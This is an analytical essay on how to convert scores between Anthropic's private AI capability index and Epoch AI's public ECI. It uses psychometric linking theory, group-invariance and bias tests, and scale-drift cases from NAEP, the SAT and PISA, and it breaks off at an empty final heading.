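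A change of method may explain some of the movement. Epoch AI based its September intervals on 500 bootstrap samples, refitting the model to randomly resampled data each time. *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* (Barry, 2026) explains the move to the Bayesian fit. Scores from before and after that change may not be strictly comparable.

Anthropic's earlier cards supply more pairs. For Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic used 11 evaluations, down from 25 at previous launches, and recalculated the score of Opus 4.7 on that smaller set. The ECI scores below are from September 1, and k is again the ratio of the two distances from Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

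| Model | AECI | Source of the AECI | ECI | k |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.7 | 154.1 | Opus 4.8 card | 155.93 | 1.08 |
| Opus 4.8 | 155.5 | Opus 4.8 card | 157.73 | 1.09 |
| Mythos 5 / Fable 5 | 161.3 | July card | 162.48 | 1.04 |
| Opus 5 | 162.1 | July card | 161.59 | 0.98 |
| Mythos 5 / Fable 5 | 159.46 | September card | 162.48 | 1.10 |
| Opus 5 | 160.73 | September card | 161.59 | 1.03 |

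These pairs should not go into one calculation, because each card comes from a different refit and a k from July applies only to July's scores. An analyst who applied July's k for Opus 5 to the September score of Mythos 5.1 would get 161.5 instead of 162.9. The same applies to newer models. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that those two models top the ECI, and Mowshowitz discusses the AECI of Mythos 5.2. A link through Mythos 5.2 should use only AECI scores from the November refit.

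k is usually a little above 1, and this looks fairly stable. For recent Claude models, one AECI point seems to correspond to slightly more than one ECI point, though the uncertainty is easily large enough that they could be equal. Models from other labs may need a different link.

Some pairs are missing because of how the organizations choose which models to score. Anthropic did not compile an AECI for Claude Sonnet 5, which has an ECI of 155.87, because the model did not advance the frontier. Claude Mythos Preview has an AECI but no public ECI, because Epoch AI's September data include no model under the Mythos name.

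### An error budget

The estimate of 162.9 depends on three uncertain scores: the AECI of Mythos 5.1, the AECI of Opus 5 and the ECI of Opus 5. A rough standard deviation for each score is the width of its 95% interval divided by 3.92, or of its 90% interval divided by 3.29. This treats the errors as symmetrical, although Anthropic's intervals extend further upward than downward. The next step is to multiply each standard deviation by the amount the estimate changes when that score rises by one point. For the ECI of Opus 5, that amount is 31.98 ÷ 30.73 = 1.04 points.

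| Source of error | Rough size in ECI points | Does Anthropic's interval for Mythos 5.1 cover it? |
|---|---|---|
| AECI of Mythos 5.1 | 2.8 (standard deviation) | Yes, but probably not in full |
| AECI of Opus 5 | 2.7 (standard deviation) | No, though Opus 5 has its own interval |
| ECI of Opus 5 | 1.8 (standard deviation) | No |
| New data and refits of the AECI | Shifts of 1.4 to 1.8 from July to September | In part |
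| Changes in the ECI | About 1 for GPT-5.6 Sol | No |
| Different tools or settings on shared benchmarks | Unknown | No |
| Internal benchmarks that favor certain abilities | Unknown | No |
| A true link that is curved | Unknown | No |

If the errors in the top three rows were independent, the estimate would have a standard deviation of √(2.8² + 2.7² + 1.8²), or about 4.3 points. But Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5 probably took many of the same benchmarks, so their AECI errors partly cancel in the conversion. If those two errors had a correlation of 0.8, for instance, the standard deviation would be 2.5 points.

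A 95% interval would then extend 5 to 8 points on either side of 162.9, or roughly four to seven months of progress. The two links' estimates, 162.9 and 165.3, are well within each other's range. If Anthropic's intervals are only half as wide as they should be because the refits share so many benchmarks, the standard deviation would be 3.9 to 8 points.

None of this includes the unknown rows, and refits on random subsets of benchmarks can't measure them. Suppose ten of a lab's internal benchmarks test nearly the same coding skill. A refit on a random 80% of the benchmarks keeps about eight of the ten, so the index gives that skill almost the same weight every time. The chance of dropping all ten is about one in ten million. In a separate check, Anthropic removed whole families of benchmarks and found the slope ratio relatively stable. But it gave no figures, and a stable slope ratio is weak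 evidence about individual scores.

Every refit also includes all the models and uses the same recorded scores. If Anthropic got higher scores from its own models than Epoch AI did on most of the shared benchmarks, nearly every refit would have the same bias, and the interval would be narrow but centered on the wrong value.

Anthropic could measure part of this with little work by leaving out each shared benchmark and each shared model in turn, and publishing how much the gap between Claude and GPT models changes. It could also publish AECI scores from a single refit for its older models. The anchors in the September link are all at 130 or near 160, so they can't be used to determine the link's shape in between. Epoch AI already lists scores in that range for Claude 3.7 Sonnet (141.80), Claude Sonnet 4.5 (146.93), Claude Opus 4.5 (149.97) and Claude Opus 4.6 (154.98). With AECI scores for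 those four, anyone could check whether the link is a straight line.

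## Whether the link depends on which models are used

Every anchor in the September link is a Claude model, so the link could convert scores accurately for Claude models but not for OpenAI's GPT models or Google's Gemini models. This can happen whenever two tests weight abilities differently and two groups have different strengths, as with the North and South schools.

Linn, McLaughlin and Thissen (2009) point out in *Utility and Validity of NAEP Linking Efforts* that if groups of test takers have different links, a change in the mix of groups changes the overall link for everyone. With AI models, the mix changes at every release.

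### Measuring the disagreement between groups

Dorans and Holland, who set out the five requirements for equating, also proposed a way to measure how far a link fails this one. The analyst calculates one link from all the test takers and a separate link from each group. At a given score x, the root mean square difference (RMSD) is

RMSD(x) = √( Σ over groups of w × [group link(x) − overall link(x)]² ) ÷ σ

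where w is the group's share of the test takers and σ is the standard deviation of scores on the target scale. Squaring stops errors in opposite directions from canceling, and dividing by σ allows comparisons between tests with different units.

Suppose 5 Claude models and 15 other models have scores on both a private and a public index. Across all 20 models, both indices have a standard deviation of 10. Within each group, scores also have the same spread on both indices, so every link has a k of 1.

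| Group | Models | Private average | Public average | Link from matching averages and spreads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | 5 | 153 | 147 | public = private − 6 |
| Other | 15 | 149 | 151 | public = private + 2 |
| All | 20 | 150 | 150 | public = private |

The overall link puts Claude models 6 points too high and the others 2 points too low. The RMSD is √(0.25 × 6² + 0.75 × 2²) ÷ 10 = 0.35, or 35% of a standard deviation. The RMSD is the same at every score because the links are parallel. When the slopes differ, it varies along the scale, and Dorans and Holland's second measure, the REMSD, averages these values. Both measures weight groups by size, so they can be low even when the error for a small group is large.

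If the lab adds ten Claude models with the same average scores, the two groups are equal in size and the overall link becomes public = private − 2. Every converted score falls by two points, although neither the benchmarks nor the two group links have changed.

The usual threshold, called a "difference that matters," is half of one reported score point, because smaller differences mostly disappear in rounding. Von Davier, Manalo and Rijmen (2008), in *Theoretical and Empirical Standard Errors for Two Population Invariance Measures*, applied it to two forms of a 40-question licensing exam. Scores had a standard deviation of 7.17, so the threshold was 0.5 ÷ 7.17 = 0.07. With separate links for men and women, the RMSD never exceeded 0.05, and the REMSD was 0.01.

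That apparent pass is uncertain, because the RMSD had a standard error of up to 0.10. At most scores its 95% interval extended past the threshold, even though about 5,400 people had taken each form. The REMSD was more precise, with a standard error of 0.02 in the full data, but this rose to about 0.10 in samples of 500, which is more than the threshold. AI models with scores on both indices would give somewhat better precision than separate groups of people, because the same models supply both averages, but there are far too few of them to establish that a link passes.

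For an index reported in whole points with a standard deviation of 10, the threshold would be 0.05, or half a point, and the invented example is seven times that. This threshold is too strict here, because half an ECI point is about two weeks of progress at the recent rate, and the best models' scores are uncertain by about three points in either direction. An error of six points in one lab's link would do harm, but an error of half a point would not.

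### Boys, girls and four states

In *Linking Statewide Tests to the National Assessment of Educational Progress* (1994), Linn and Kiplinger tested links between commercial mathematics tests and the National Assessment (NAEP). They matched scores at the same percentile, using eighth-grade results from four states. Two of the states had recorded students' sex, so they could calculate those links separately for boys and girls. The table shows the results for one of these two states. The last column assumes equal numbers of boys and girls and uses the state's NAEP standard deviation of 30.

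| Score on the state's test | Percentile | NAEP score, overall link | NAEP score, boys' link | NAEP score, girls' link | RMSD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 28 | 5th | 196 | 200 | 189 | 0.19 |
| 65 | 50th | 253 | 258 | 250 | 0.14 |
| 105 | 95th | 309 | 311 | 308 | 0.05 |

The 11-point gap at the bottom is more than a third of a standard deviation and about four times its standard error. In the second state, the largest gap was 8 points.

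Differences in content seemed a likely cause, because most questions on the commercial tests concerned numbers and arithmetic, only one of NAEP's five topics. Linn and Kiplinger repeated the analysis with NAEP's scores for that topic alone, but the gaps between boys and girls stayed about as large. Tests that cover the same topic can apparently still favor different groups.

The links did not last, either. When Linn and Kiplinger used the 1990 links to predict NAEP results for 1992, the predictions missed by more than sampling error in all four states, and by as much as 10 points in one. The predictions were usually good near the middle of the score distribution and worse at the ends. Linn and Kiplinger concluded that such links could estimate a state's average but not the scores of its best or weakest students. This is discouraging for AI because the argument there is about the best models.

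A study by Ercikan compared states and found that the same high score on a commercial scale converted to 305 on NAEP in one state and 325 in another, a gap of almost two-thirds of a standard deviation. Sampling error would account for only a couple of those points.

Whether such a gap matters depends on the use. Linn and colleagues describe two colleges whose applicants produced different concordances between the ACT and the SAT, with gaps of up to 40 SAT points. Yet replacing the national table with each college's own table changed the consistency of decisions near the admission cutoff by only about 0.01, because individual scores already contain other errors as large as those gaps. The gap would matter more for an average over all the applicants, since the individual errors would mostly cancel but the error in the link would remain. Similarly, a biased link might do little harm to a rough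 estimate for one Claude model but still distort a comparison between Anthropic's models and other labs' models.

### Claude models as a separate group

Developers train their models on different data and for different purposes. *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead* (2025) argues that researchers therefore cannot assume that a benchmark measures the same thing in every model, although they can still rank models by their scores on it.

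Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* gives some evidence of such a difference. It uses principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sum of benchmark scores that captures the most variation among models, then the one that captures the most of the remaining variation. The first component accounted for about half of the variation and gave every benchmark a positive weight, as one would expect of general capability.

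The second component gave high weights to tests of agentic work, such as OSWorld, in which a model operates a computer. It gave negative weights to two vision tests and to the hardest tier of FrontierMath. The five highest-scoring models on this component were all Claude models and the five lowest were all OpenAI models, hence the name "Claudiness."

The evidence is only suggestive. The second component barely exceeded what random data would produce. Many scores were also missing, and Epoch AI filled each gap using the five most similar models. If the models most similar to a Claude model are other Claude models, this could make Claude models look more alike than they are. But Epoch AI's later scores fit the pattern, since GPT-6 Astra led the overall index while Claude Fable 5.1 led on software engineering.

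Claudiness also affects the unit of the ECI, which depends on the gap between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5. Both releases of Claude 3.5 Sonnet are among the five most Claude-like models in the analysis, and GPT-5 is the least Claude-like. The two would be closer together before scaling on an index with more agentic benchmarks. Suppose the gap between them is 1.0 on a balanced set of benchmarks and 0.8 on an agentic one. Scaling turns both gaps into 20 points, so one unscaled unit becomes 20 points on the first index and 25 on the second. Two equally Claude-like models that were half a unit apart before scaling would then differ by 10 points on the first index and 12.5 on the second.

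The AECI could be stretched in this way only if Anthropic also fixes GPT-5 at 150, which it has not confirmed. The published scores show no sign of stretching. It would make one AECI point equal to less than one ECI point (0.8 in this example), but the estimates of k for recent Claude models are mostly a little above 1.

Epoch AI considers two explanations for the large first component. In a "deep" world, one underlying ability determines performance on all kinds of tasks, so a developer that improves it improves everything. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are separate, but developers work on all of them at once because customers want them all. Benchmark scores would look much the same in both worlds. The difference matters for a link because, in the contingent world, a lab that moves staff from mathematics to coding changes the relation between its private index and a public one.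 Epoch AI takes Claudiness as slight evidence for the contingent world.

Correlations between benchmarks point to a strong common factor. Epoch AI grouped benchmarks into mathematics, coding, reasoning and other, and compared how they rank models. The median rank correlation was 0.79 between benchmarks in the same category and 0.68 between benchmarks in different categories. The small gap suggests that a benchmark's subject has only a modest effect on how it ranks models. But Epoch AI warns that a wide range of model release dates inflates such correlations.

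### An index with four scores per model

If one number leaves something out, an index can have several. In multidimensional IRT, each model has a capability on every axis, and each benchmark has a weight for every axis. With two axes, the formula is

expected score = 1 / (1 + exp(−(a₁C₁ + a₂C₂ − d)))

where a₁ and a₂ are the benchmark's weights and d sets how high the weighted sum must be for a score of 50%. Suppose model X has capabilities of 2 for agentic work and 1 for science, while model Y has 1 and 2. On a benchmark with weights of 1 and 0.2, X has a weighted sum of 2.2 and Y has 1.4, so X does better. With the weights swapped, Y does better. No single capability score for each model could produce both results.

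A four-axis extension of the ECI, posted in 2026, separates abstract puzzles, scientific knowledge, agentic work and older question-answering tests. It predicts scores left out of the fit considerably better than a one-axis version does. But only about 6% of the possible scores were available, and repeated runs of the fit produced different axes. The runs produced the same axes only after two assumptions were added. One concerns the order of human experts and non-experts, and the other is that new releases in a model family tend to improve on their predecessors. The second assumption is reasonable, but it makes the index a poor tool for judging how fast a lab's models improve.

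Linking would also become harder. A link between two one-axis indices has two unknowns, k and m. If each of the four scores on one index can depend on all four scores on the other, the link has 20 unknowns (16 multipliers and 4 shifts), which a handful of shared models cannot determine.

### Testing a benchmark for bias toward one lab

It is more practical to keep a single axis and look for benchmarks that work differently for different labs. In testing, a question shows differential item functioning (DIF) if equally able people from different groups have different chances of answering it correctly. A difference in average scores is not enough to show DIF, because one group may be more able.

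*Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* (2026) applies this idea to HarmBench, a benchmark that tests whether models refuse harmful requests. In one comparison, it uses 21 OpenAI models and 11 Anthropic models, because no other developer had enough models. Anthropic's average was slightly higher, at 0.889 against 0.866, but the DIF test matches models on their estimated tendency to refuse before comparing them. If matched models from the two labs still differ on a request, that request measures something besides refusal.

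An analyst could test a capability index in much the same way:

1. Choose some benchmarks on which the labs' models seem to behave alike, and use them as an anchor.
2. Estimate every model's capability from the anchor alone.
3. On each remaining benchmark, compare the scores of models from different labs that have the same capability.
4. Require stronger evidence as the number of comparisons grows, because some differences will arise by chance.

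For example, suppose Claude models with a capability of 150 average 60% on a coding benchmark, while GPT models with the same capability average 50%. If the benchmark has a slope of 0.10, it is effectively about 4 capability points easier for Claude models (ln(0.6 ÷ 0.4) ÷ 0.10 ≈ 4). An index made up of such benchmarks would need a different m for each lab, and also a different k if the advantage grew with capability.

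Dhar, Peng and Søgaard (2026) studied translated benchmarks in *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* by giving about 100 models the same questions in several languages. They used the quarter of questions whose difficulty ranking changed least as an anchor to align each language's scale with the English one, then tested the remaining questions. They found that translation had made particular questions harder or easier relative to the others, which adjusting for the language as a whole could not correct.

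The method cannot detect a bias shared by most of the anchor benchmarks. If most of a lab's internal benchmarks are 4 points easier for its own models, a fit to all of them will overestimate those models' capability by 4 points. The few unbiased benchmarks will then look biased against the lab.

A difference between scaffolds can also be mistaken for a difference between labs. *Model or Scaffold?* (Bulut, 2026) analyzed 166 runs of SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software problems. Across all runs, the model accounted for 53% of the variation in ability and the scaffold for 38%, but this split is hard to trust because 93 of the 111 models appeared with only one scaffold. In the 35 runs where models and scaffolds overlapped enough to separate their effects, the model accounted for 81% and the scaffold for 14%.

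The remaining 5% came from particular pairings of model and scaffold. Claude 3.5 Sonnet got its best score, 53%, in one company's scaffold, but GPT-4o scored only 26% there, compared with 38% to 39% in two other scaffolds. If Anthropic tests its own models in one scaffold and takes competitors' scores from another, the scaffold's effect will look like an effect of the lab in a DIF test. Anyone testing the AECI for DIF would need scores from several labs' models on the internal benchmarks, all run in the same scaffolds.

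### Few models, many of them related

Even with the right data, there might be too few AI models for reliable estimates. Jiang, Kwon and colleagues (2026) tested estimation methods with simulated data in *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?* They generated artificial responses under three common IRT models, using realistic question parameters and spreads of capability from six benchmarks, and then tried to recover the original values with four estimation methods. Across 18,000 conditions, the traditional methods could become too slow for large benchmarks. The faster ones could give unreliable rankings and question estimates when there were few AI models or their capabilities did not follow a bell curve.

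Bulut notes that the study found poor estimates of question parameters with 30 test takers. Fitting separate curves for Claude models could have the same problem, since Anthropic has not released many more than 30 models.

The results do not carry over directly to the ECI or the AECI. Both indices use average scores on whole benchmarks, which are less noisy than answers to single questions, and the ECI has few enough benchmarks to use a slower method. But AI models do form clusters, because each lab releases them in families, and they are not a random sample from a larger population. Jiang and colleagues' remedy, as Bulut describes it, is to simulate data from one's own fitted model. Epoch AI or Anthropic could treat its fitted capabilities and difficulties as the truth, generate artificial scores for the model-benchmark pairs that have real scores, and refit the index. If the refitted index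 did not recover the gaps between Claude and GPT models, the gaps estimated from real scores would be doubtful too.

Models from one family also provide less evidence than their number suggests. If any two of n models have errors with a correlation of r, their average is as precise as the average of

n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × r)

independent models. Suppose an analyst uses 12 Claude models to estimate a link for all language models, and their deviations from the general link have a correlation of 0.5 because they share training data and methods. The formula gives 12 ÷ 6.5, or 1.8. Another Claude model would add almost nothing, while a model from a lab not yet in the sample would add a lot.

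Costa (2026), in *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, calculated how many shared models it takes to detect an error in a link's slope. One link, between two versions of METR's time horizon, had seven shared models, and the other, between MMLU and a harder successor, MMLU-Pro, had six. For either link, a departure from a slope of 1 had to be at least about 25% to have an 80% chance of being detected. Detecting a 10% departure would have taken roughly 31 models for the first link and 23 for the second.

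Detecting a difference between two labs' slopes takes even more models, because both slopes are uncertain. With the same noise and spread of scores, each lab would need about twice as many, or roughly 46 to 62. The September link has only three anchors, too few to detect a 10% difference in k between Claude and GPT models. The reversed order of Opus 5 and Mythos 5 cannot show such a difference either, because it involves only two models.

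Costa also found that the slope depends on the scale used for the scores. For MMLU and MMLU-Pro, it was 0.98 on the logistic scale that capability indices use and 1.31 in percentages. A difference in slope between groups of models could therefore come partly from the choice of scale.

### When one number is enough

Defenders of a single index can answer that these are minor corrections to a strong general pattern. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) analyzed 156 models on ten benchmarks and found that one factor explained 75% of the variation. A standard test for the number of factors supported only one. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) analyzed 19 models on five benchmarks and found that the first component explained 90% of the variation and the second 7%.

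Studies disagree about how many factors underlie benchmark scores. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) reviews earlier work, some of which supports a general factor. In one study, the average correlation between benchmarks was 0.73. Other studies settled on two or three factors. The number of factors seems to depend a good deal on which models and benchmarks are analyzed.

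The first factor is large partly because the data include models from many years. Suppose general capability has a standard deviation of 10 points across all models since 2020, and differences in specialization add an independent standard deviation of 3 points. General capability then explains 10² ÷ (10² + 3²), or 92% of the variance. Among models released in the past few months, general capability might have a standard deviation of only 2 points. If specialization still adds 3 points, general capability explains 2² ÷ (2² + 3²), or 31%.

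Two models with nearly the same total score can have different strengths. *Diagnosing Model–Item Interactions in Language Model Benchmarks with LSIRM* (2026) gives the example of OpenBuddy and Smaug, two models of the same size. They differ by only seven correct answers on a benchmark of 5,761 questions, yet one is better at putting adjectives in order and the other at a type of logic puzzle.

A single factor is enough to rank GPT-5 above GPT-4 in capability, or to convert an AECI score into a rough ECI score with a margin of several points, because the differences in general capability are then much larger than the differences in specialization. When two labs' scores are only two points apart, a single factor can't settle which lab has the better model.

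If a link is wrong by the same number of points for every Claude model, the error cancels in a trend that includes only Claude models, but not in one that follows the best model from any lab. This is one reason to keep Anthropic-only and all-lab estimates separate. In the invented example with 20 models, the two groups' links differ by 8 points. If a Claude model replaced a GPT model of equal public capability as the best model, the private index would jump by 8 points, which is about seven months of progress at the recent rate.

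Even a trend among Claude models alone is reliable only if their specialization stays constant. Suppose Anthropic's models gain 10 points of general capability a year, and one year they gain an extra 4 points on the kinds of work that its internal benchmarks favor. The private index would rise by 14 points that year, while a public index without those benchmarks would rise by 10. The general factor would still explain most of the variation among all models released since 2020.

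## How scales drift over time

A link between two scales can be accurate when an analyst calculates it and wrong a year later, because both scales keep changing. Organizations add tests, drop old ones and alter how they run them, and each change can slightly shift what a given score means. Testing specialists call this scale drift. It matters most for claims about how fast scores are rising, because it can look exactly like progress.

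### How small errors add up

Exam boards usually link each year's form to the previous year's, in a chain that goes back to the first form. Every link adds an error. If the errors are independent and each has a standard deviation of s, their total after n links has a standard deviation of s√n. This standard deviation grows more slowly than n because positive and negative errors partly cancel. Errors in the same direction don't cancel, so if every link is b points too generous, the scale is b × n points too generous after n links.

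The table uses s = 1.5 and b = 0.5.

| Number of links | Standard deviation of the random error | Accumulated bias |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| 4 | 3.0 | 2.0 |
| 9 | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| 16 | 6.0 | 8.0 |

A bias of half a point would be very hard to notice in a single link, where random errors are typically three times as large. But over a chain of links, the accumulated bias equals the typical accumulated random error after (s/b)² links, where s is the typical random error per link and b is the bias per link. In this example, that takes nine links.

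PISA, the OECD's international survey of 15-year-olds in reading, mathematics and science, includes linking error when it reports how a country's average has changed:

standard error of the change = √(SE₁² + SE₂² + LE²)

SE₁ and SE₂ are the standard errors of the two averages, which depend mainly on how many students took the test. LE is the linking error, which comes from linking the two surveys. The OECD's *Comparing reading, mathematics and science performance across PISA cycles* (2019) lists the linking errors for comparisons with 2018, in points on a scale that originally had a standard deviation of 100.

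| Compared with 2018 | Reading | Mathematics | Science |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2000 | 4.04 | – | – |
| 2003 | 7.77 | 2.80 | – |
| 2006 | 5.24 | 3.18 | 3.47 |
| 2009 | 3.52 | 3.54 | 3.59 |
| 2012 | 3.74 | 3.34 | 4.01 |
| 2015 | 3.93 | 2.33 | 1.51 |

Suppose a country's reading average rose by 8 points between 2015 and 2018, and each average has a standard error of 2.5. If we ignore linking error, the standard error of the change is 3.5, and the rise looks real. Including the linking error of 3.93 increases the standard error to √(2.5² + 2.5² + 3.93²), or 5.3, so the rise could easily be chance.

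Testing more students would not help much, because that reduces only SE₁ and SE₂. Even if every student in the country had taken both tests, the linking error for reading between 2003 and 2018 would still give a 95% margin of error of about 15 points.

PISA's figures do not follow the square-root rule. Reading scores from 2018 are harder to compare with those from 2003 than with those from 2000, so the quality of the link between two surveys apparently matters more than the number of years between them.

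A linking error that is the same for every country doesn't affect comparisons of countries' gains. If the 2018 scale is 4 points too generous, every country's gain looks 4 points too large, but the country that improved most still shows the largest gain.

### The fall in American reading scores in 1986

The National Assessment (NAEP), the federal test of American students, once produced a large false trend from one assessment to the next. Between 1984 and 1986, the estimated reading ability of 17-year-olds fell sharply, while that of 9-year-olds fell less and that of 13-year-olds rose slightly. Haertel (2016) writes in *Future of NAEP Long-Term Trend Assessments* that the drop among 17-year-olds was too drastic to be credible.

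Rothman (1988) reported in *Drop in Scores On Reading Test Baffles Experts* that officials had several reasons to distrust the result. Scores in the other subjects looked normal, and neither test publishers nor state officials had seen a similar decline in reading. NAEP held back its report and looked for a cause. It even considered whether the space shuttle Challenger explosion, which happened on a testing day, had upset the students.

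The first inquiry, *The NAEP 1985-86 Reading Anomaly* (Beaton, Ferris and colleagues, 1988), ruled out errors in sampling, scaling and quality control. That left the many changes NAEP had made to the assessment itself, but nobody could tell from existing data how much those changes mattered. The 1984 and 1986 students had taken different versions, so the effect of the changes could not be separated from differences between the students.

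The questions had moved to other places in the booklets and had different questions around them. Rothman (1988), *NAEP's 'Anomaly' Blamed on Changes In Test's Design*, reports that an outside panel under Edward Haertel also found that students had taken the 1986 test 22 days earlier in the year and had answered more questions about their backgrounds. The gap between strong and weak readers had widened, and the panel suspected that the changes had hurt weaker students most. It also thought the 1984 scores might have been unusually high, because stricter graduation requirements may have led more weak students to drop out before the test.

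One panelist, the Harvard reading specialist Jeanne Chall, argued that the decline was real and reflected changes in teaching, such as a move away from phonics in the early grades. The majority replied that curricula do not change that fast. Chall's example also explains the 9-year-olds' scores better than those of the 17-year-olds, which fell most.

In 1988, NAEP ran an experiment that could test these explanations. It gave the 1984 version of the test to one group of students and the 1986 version to a comparable group. Testing specialists call this a bridge study. Apart from chance, any difference between the two groups' average scores must come from the versions. The scores below are invented to show the calculation.

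| Year of testing | Average on the 1984 version | Average on the 1986 version |
|---|---|---|
| 1984 | 300 | – |
| 1986 | – | 288 |
| 1988 | 300 | 290 |

The average score appeared to fall 12 points from 1984 to 1986. But in 1988, equally able students scored 10 points lower on the newer version of the test than on the older one, so the 1986 average would have been about 298 on the older version. The change of version therefore explains 10 of the 12 points, and a decline in students' reading explains the other 2.

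*The Effect of Changes in the National Assessment* (Zwick, Beaton and colleagues, 1990) analyzes the real experiment in full over 257 pages. Its main conclusions, according to *'Anomaly' in 1986 Reading Results Is Reconfirmed* (Rothman, 1990), were that reading had declined slightly at all three ages by 1986 and returned to its 1984 level by 1988, and that the new context of the questions most likely caused the larger declines first reported. The experiment therefore explained most, but not all, of the sharp fall among 17-year-olds. NAEP again withheld the 1986 results because researchers did not fully understand them.

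Among 13-year-olds, a slight rise had turned into a slight decline. The new version had apparently made their scores a little too high and the other two groups' scores too low, so one correction for all students would have been wrong for some of them.

The episode exposed a weakness in item response theory, which assumes that the chance of a right answer depends only on the student's ability and the question's parameters. NAEP's technical documentation page *Context Effects* acknowledges that a question's position, the questions around it and the timing always have some effect too. These effects can be large enough to hide a small change over time. NAEP now keeps its questions in fixed blocks with the same timing, and replaces only a few blocks after each assessment. Where it can, it links scales through equivalent random samples of students instead of shared questions, because a shared question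 may not work the same way in a new setting.

### Slower drift in the SAT and PISA

NAEP's officials noticed their problem because the fall was so large. Drift of a point or two a year is harder to see, so researchers look for it by equating an old form directly to a recent one. They then compare the result with the scores that the chain of links produced.

Modu and Stern (1975), in *The Stability of the SAT Score Scale*, linked the December 1973 SAT directly to forms from the 1960s. Under that link, students would have scored 14 points lower than reported on the verbal section and 17 points lower in mathematics. SAT scores have a standard deviation of roughly 100 points. Average scores were falling in those years, so the drift hid part of the decline. Modu and Stern used the same equating procedures as the testing program and could not explain the discrepancy.

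The verbal scale had moved before. Stewart (1966) estimated in *The Stability of the SAT-Verbal Score Scale* that a student who scored 500 in 1963 was about as able as one who had scored 465 to 480 in 1948. The scale had been stable since 1953, so most of the change must have happened between 1948 and 1953.

Later studies found less drift in reading and mathematics. Liu, Curley and Low (2009), in *A Scale Drift Study*, compared a 1994 form with a 2001 form by giving both again in 2005. The verbal scale had drifted upward and the mathematics scale downward by a similar amount. Guo, Liu and colleagues (2012), in *The Stability of the Score Scales for the SAT Reasoning Test*, found that both scales drifted upward by no more than 5 points on average from 2005 to 2010. Random errors could account for this. For example, if each link typically had an error of 1 point, the total error after 25 links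 would typically be 5 points. The writing scale drifted upward by 11 points, which Guo and colleagues thought might have another cause.

In all four studies, the verbal or reading scale drifted upward. This is only weak evidence of a bias, since four coin tosses all land the same way one time in eight.

In 2015, 58 countries switched from taking PISA on paper to taking it on computers, while 14 stayed on paper. FFT Education Datalab's *Is PISA still a fair basis for comparison* (2018) called the official account of the switch's effects unclear and not very transparent. If reading on a screen lowered scores by 6 points and the survey's statisticians corrected for only 4 of them, the 58 countries would seem to have fallen 2 points behind the other 14. This error would not cancel in a comparison of countries' gains, because it would affect only some countries.

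The linking error for comparing 2018 science scores with those from 2012, before the switch, is 4.01 points. For comparisons with 2015, after the switch, it is 1.51. In reading, the two figures are almost the same. These figures may not capture the full effect of the switch, because linking error mainly measures how much a trend depends on the choice of questions. In 2015, PISA also changed how it estimates linking error, and according to *An examination of the linking error currently used in PISA*, the new figure does not measure the same uncertainty as the old one.

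### How AECI scores moved between July and September

Anthropic avoids a long chain of links by refitting the whole AECI for each report. A wrong July estimate of a benchmark's difficulty can therefore disappear in September. But refitting also makes published scores go out of date quickly.

| | July card | September 1 card | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 161.29 | 159.46 | −1.83 |
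| Claude Opus 5 | 162.1 | 160.73 | −1.4 |
| Opus 5's lead | 0.8 | 1.3 | +0.5 |

These changes equal 1.6 months of progress for Mythos 5 and 1.2 months for Opus 5, assuming the recent rate of 14 ECI points a year and that points on the two indices are roughly equal. Anthropic is right that the changes lie well within its error bars. But the September interval for Opus 5 is almost ten points wide, or about eight months of progress, so even a much larger shift would have fallen within the error bars.

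Comparing scores from different cards can make a gain look like a loss. Claude Mythos 5.1 scored 161.98 in September, below Opus 5's July score of 162.1. But within the September refit, Mythos 5.1 leads Opus 5 by 1.25 points.

The two older models fell by similar amounts. One simple explanation is that the whole scale shrank toward Claude 3.5 Sonnet, whose score stays at 130. Mythos 5 is now 5.8% closer to that model and Opus 5 is 4.3% closer, so a shrinkage of about 5% would fit both fairly well. Another is that only the newest models fell. The two explanations have different effects on the slope ratio, as an example with three invented models released a year apart shows.

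| | First model | Second model | Third model | Slope ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the refit | 140 | 150 | 165 | 15 ÷ 10 = 1.5 |
| The whole scale shrinks by 5% | 139.5 | 149 | 163.25 | 14.25 ÷ 9.5 = 1.5 |
| Only the newest model falls | 140 | 150 | 163.25 | 13.25 ÷ 10 = 1.33 |

A reader could tell which of these happened from the scores of a few older models in both refits, but not from the scores of two models near the top.

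The cause of the fall is also unknown, because the benchmark data for both models changed at the same time as Anthropic added new models to the fit. NAEP faced the same difficulty before its bridge study, but Anthropic could resolve it more easily. It would not need comparable groups, because it can run the same model on both the old and new benchmarks. Anthropic could add the new benchmarks first and the new models second, and report Opus 5's score after each step. If it had also changed its tools or effort settings, it could rerun Opus 5 under the old conditions.

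### Revisions of the ECI

Epoch AI has also revised the ECI's benchmarks, fitting method, entry rule and way of setting the scale since the 2025 paper by Ho and colleagues. It periodically adds new results to the data as well, according to its *Methodology*.

Old scores have moved as a result, by 1.4 points for o1-mini and about 1 point for GPT-5.6 Sol. These shifts are about as large as those in the AECI.

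Some of the movement could come from the two models with fixed scores. In terms of the provisional capabilities that the fit produces before scaling, a model's score is

ECI = 130 + 20 × (model − Claude 3.5 Sonnet) ÷ (GPT-5 − Claude 3.5 Sonnet).

If new data bring the two fixed models 3% closer together and change nothing else, the denominator shrinks by 3%. A model at 140 rises to 140.3, and GPT-5.6 Sol rises from 161.06 to 162.0. Sol's rise matches the observed change, though other causes could have produced it. The apparent rate of progress would also rise by 3%, from 14 points a year to 14.4, even if no model had done better on any benchmark.

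Because Epoch AI publishes its data and code, an outsider could measure the effects of new data and new methods separately by fitting both the old and the new data with each method. If GPT-5.6 Sol scored 161.1 with the old data under either method and 162 with the new data under either method, the change would come from the data. Until somebody does this, a quoted ECI score should include a date.

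### Refitting everything or keeping old values

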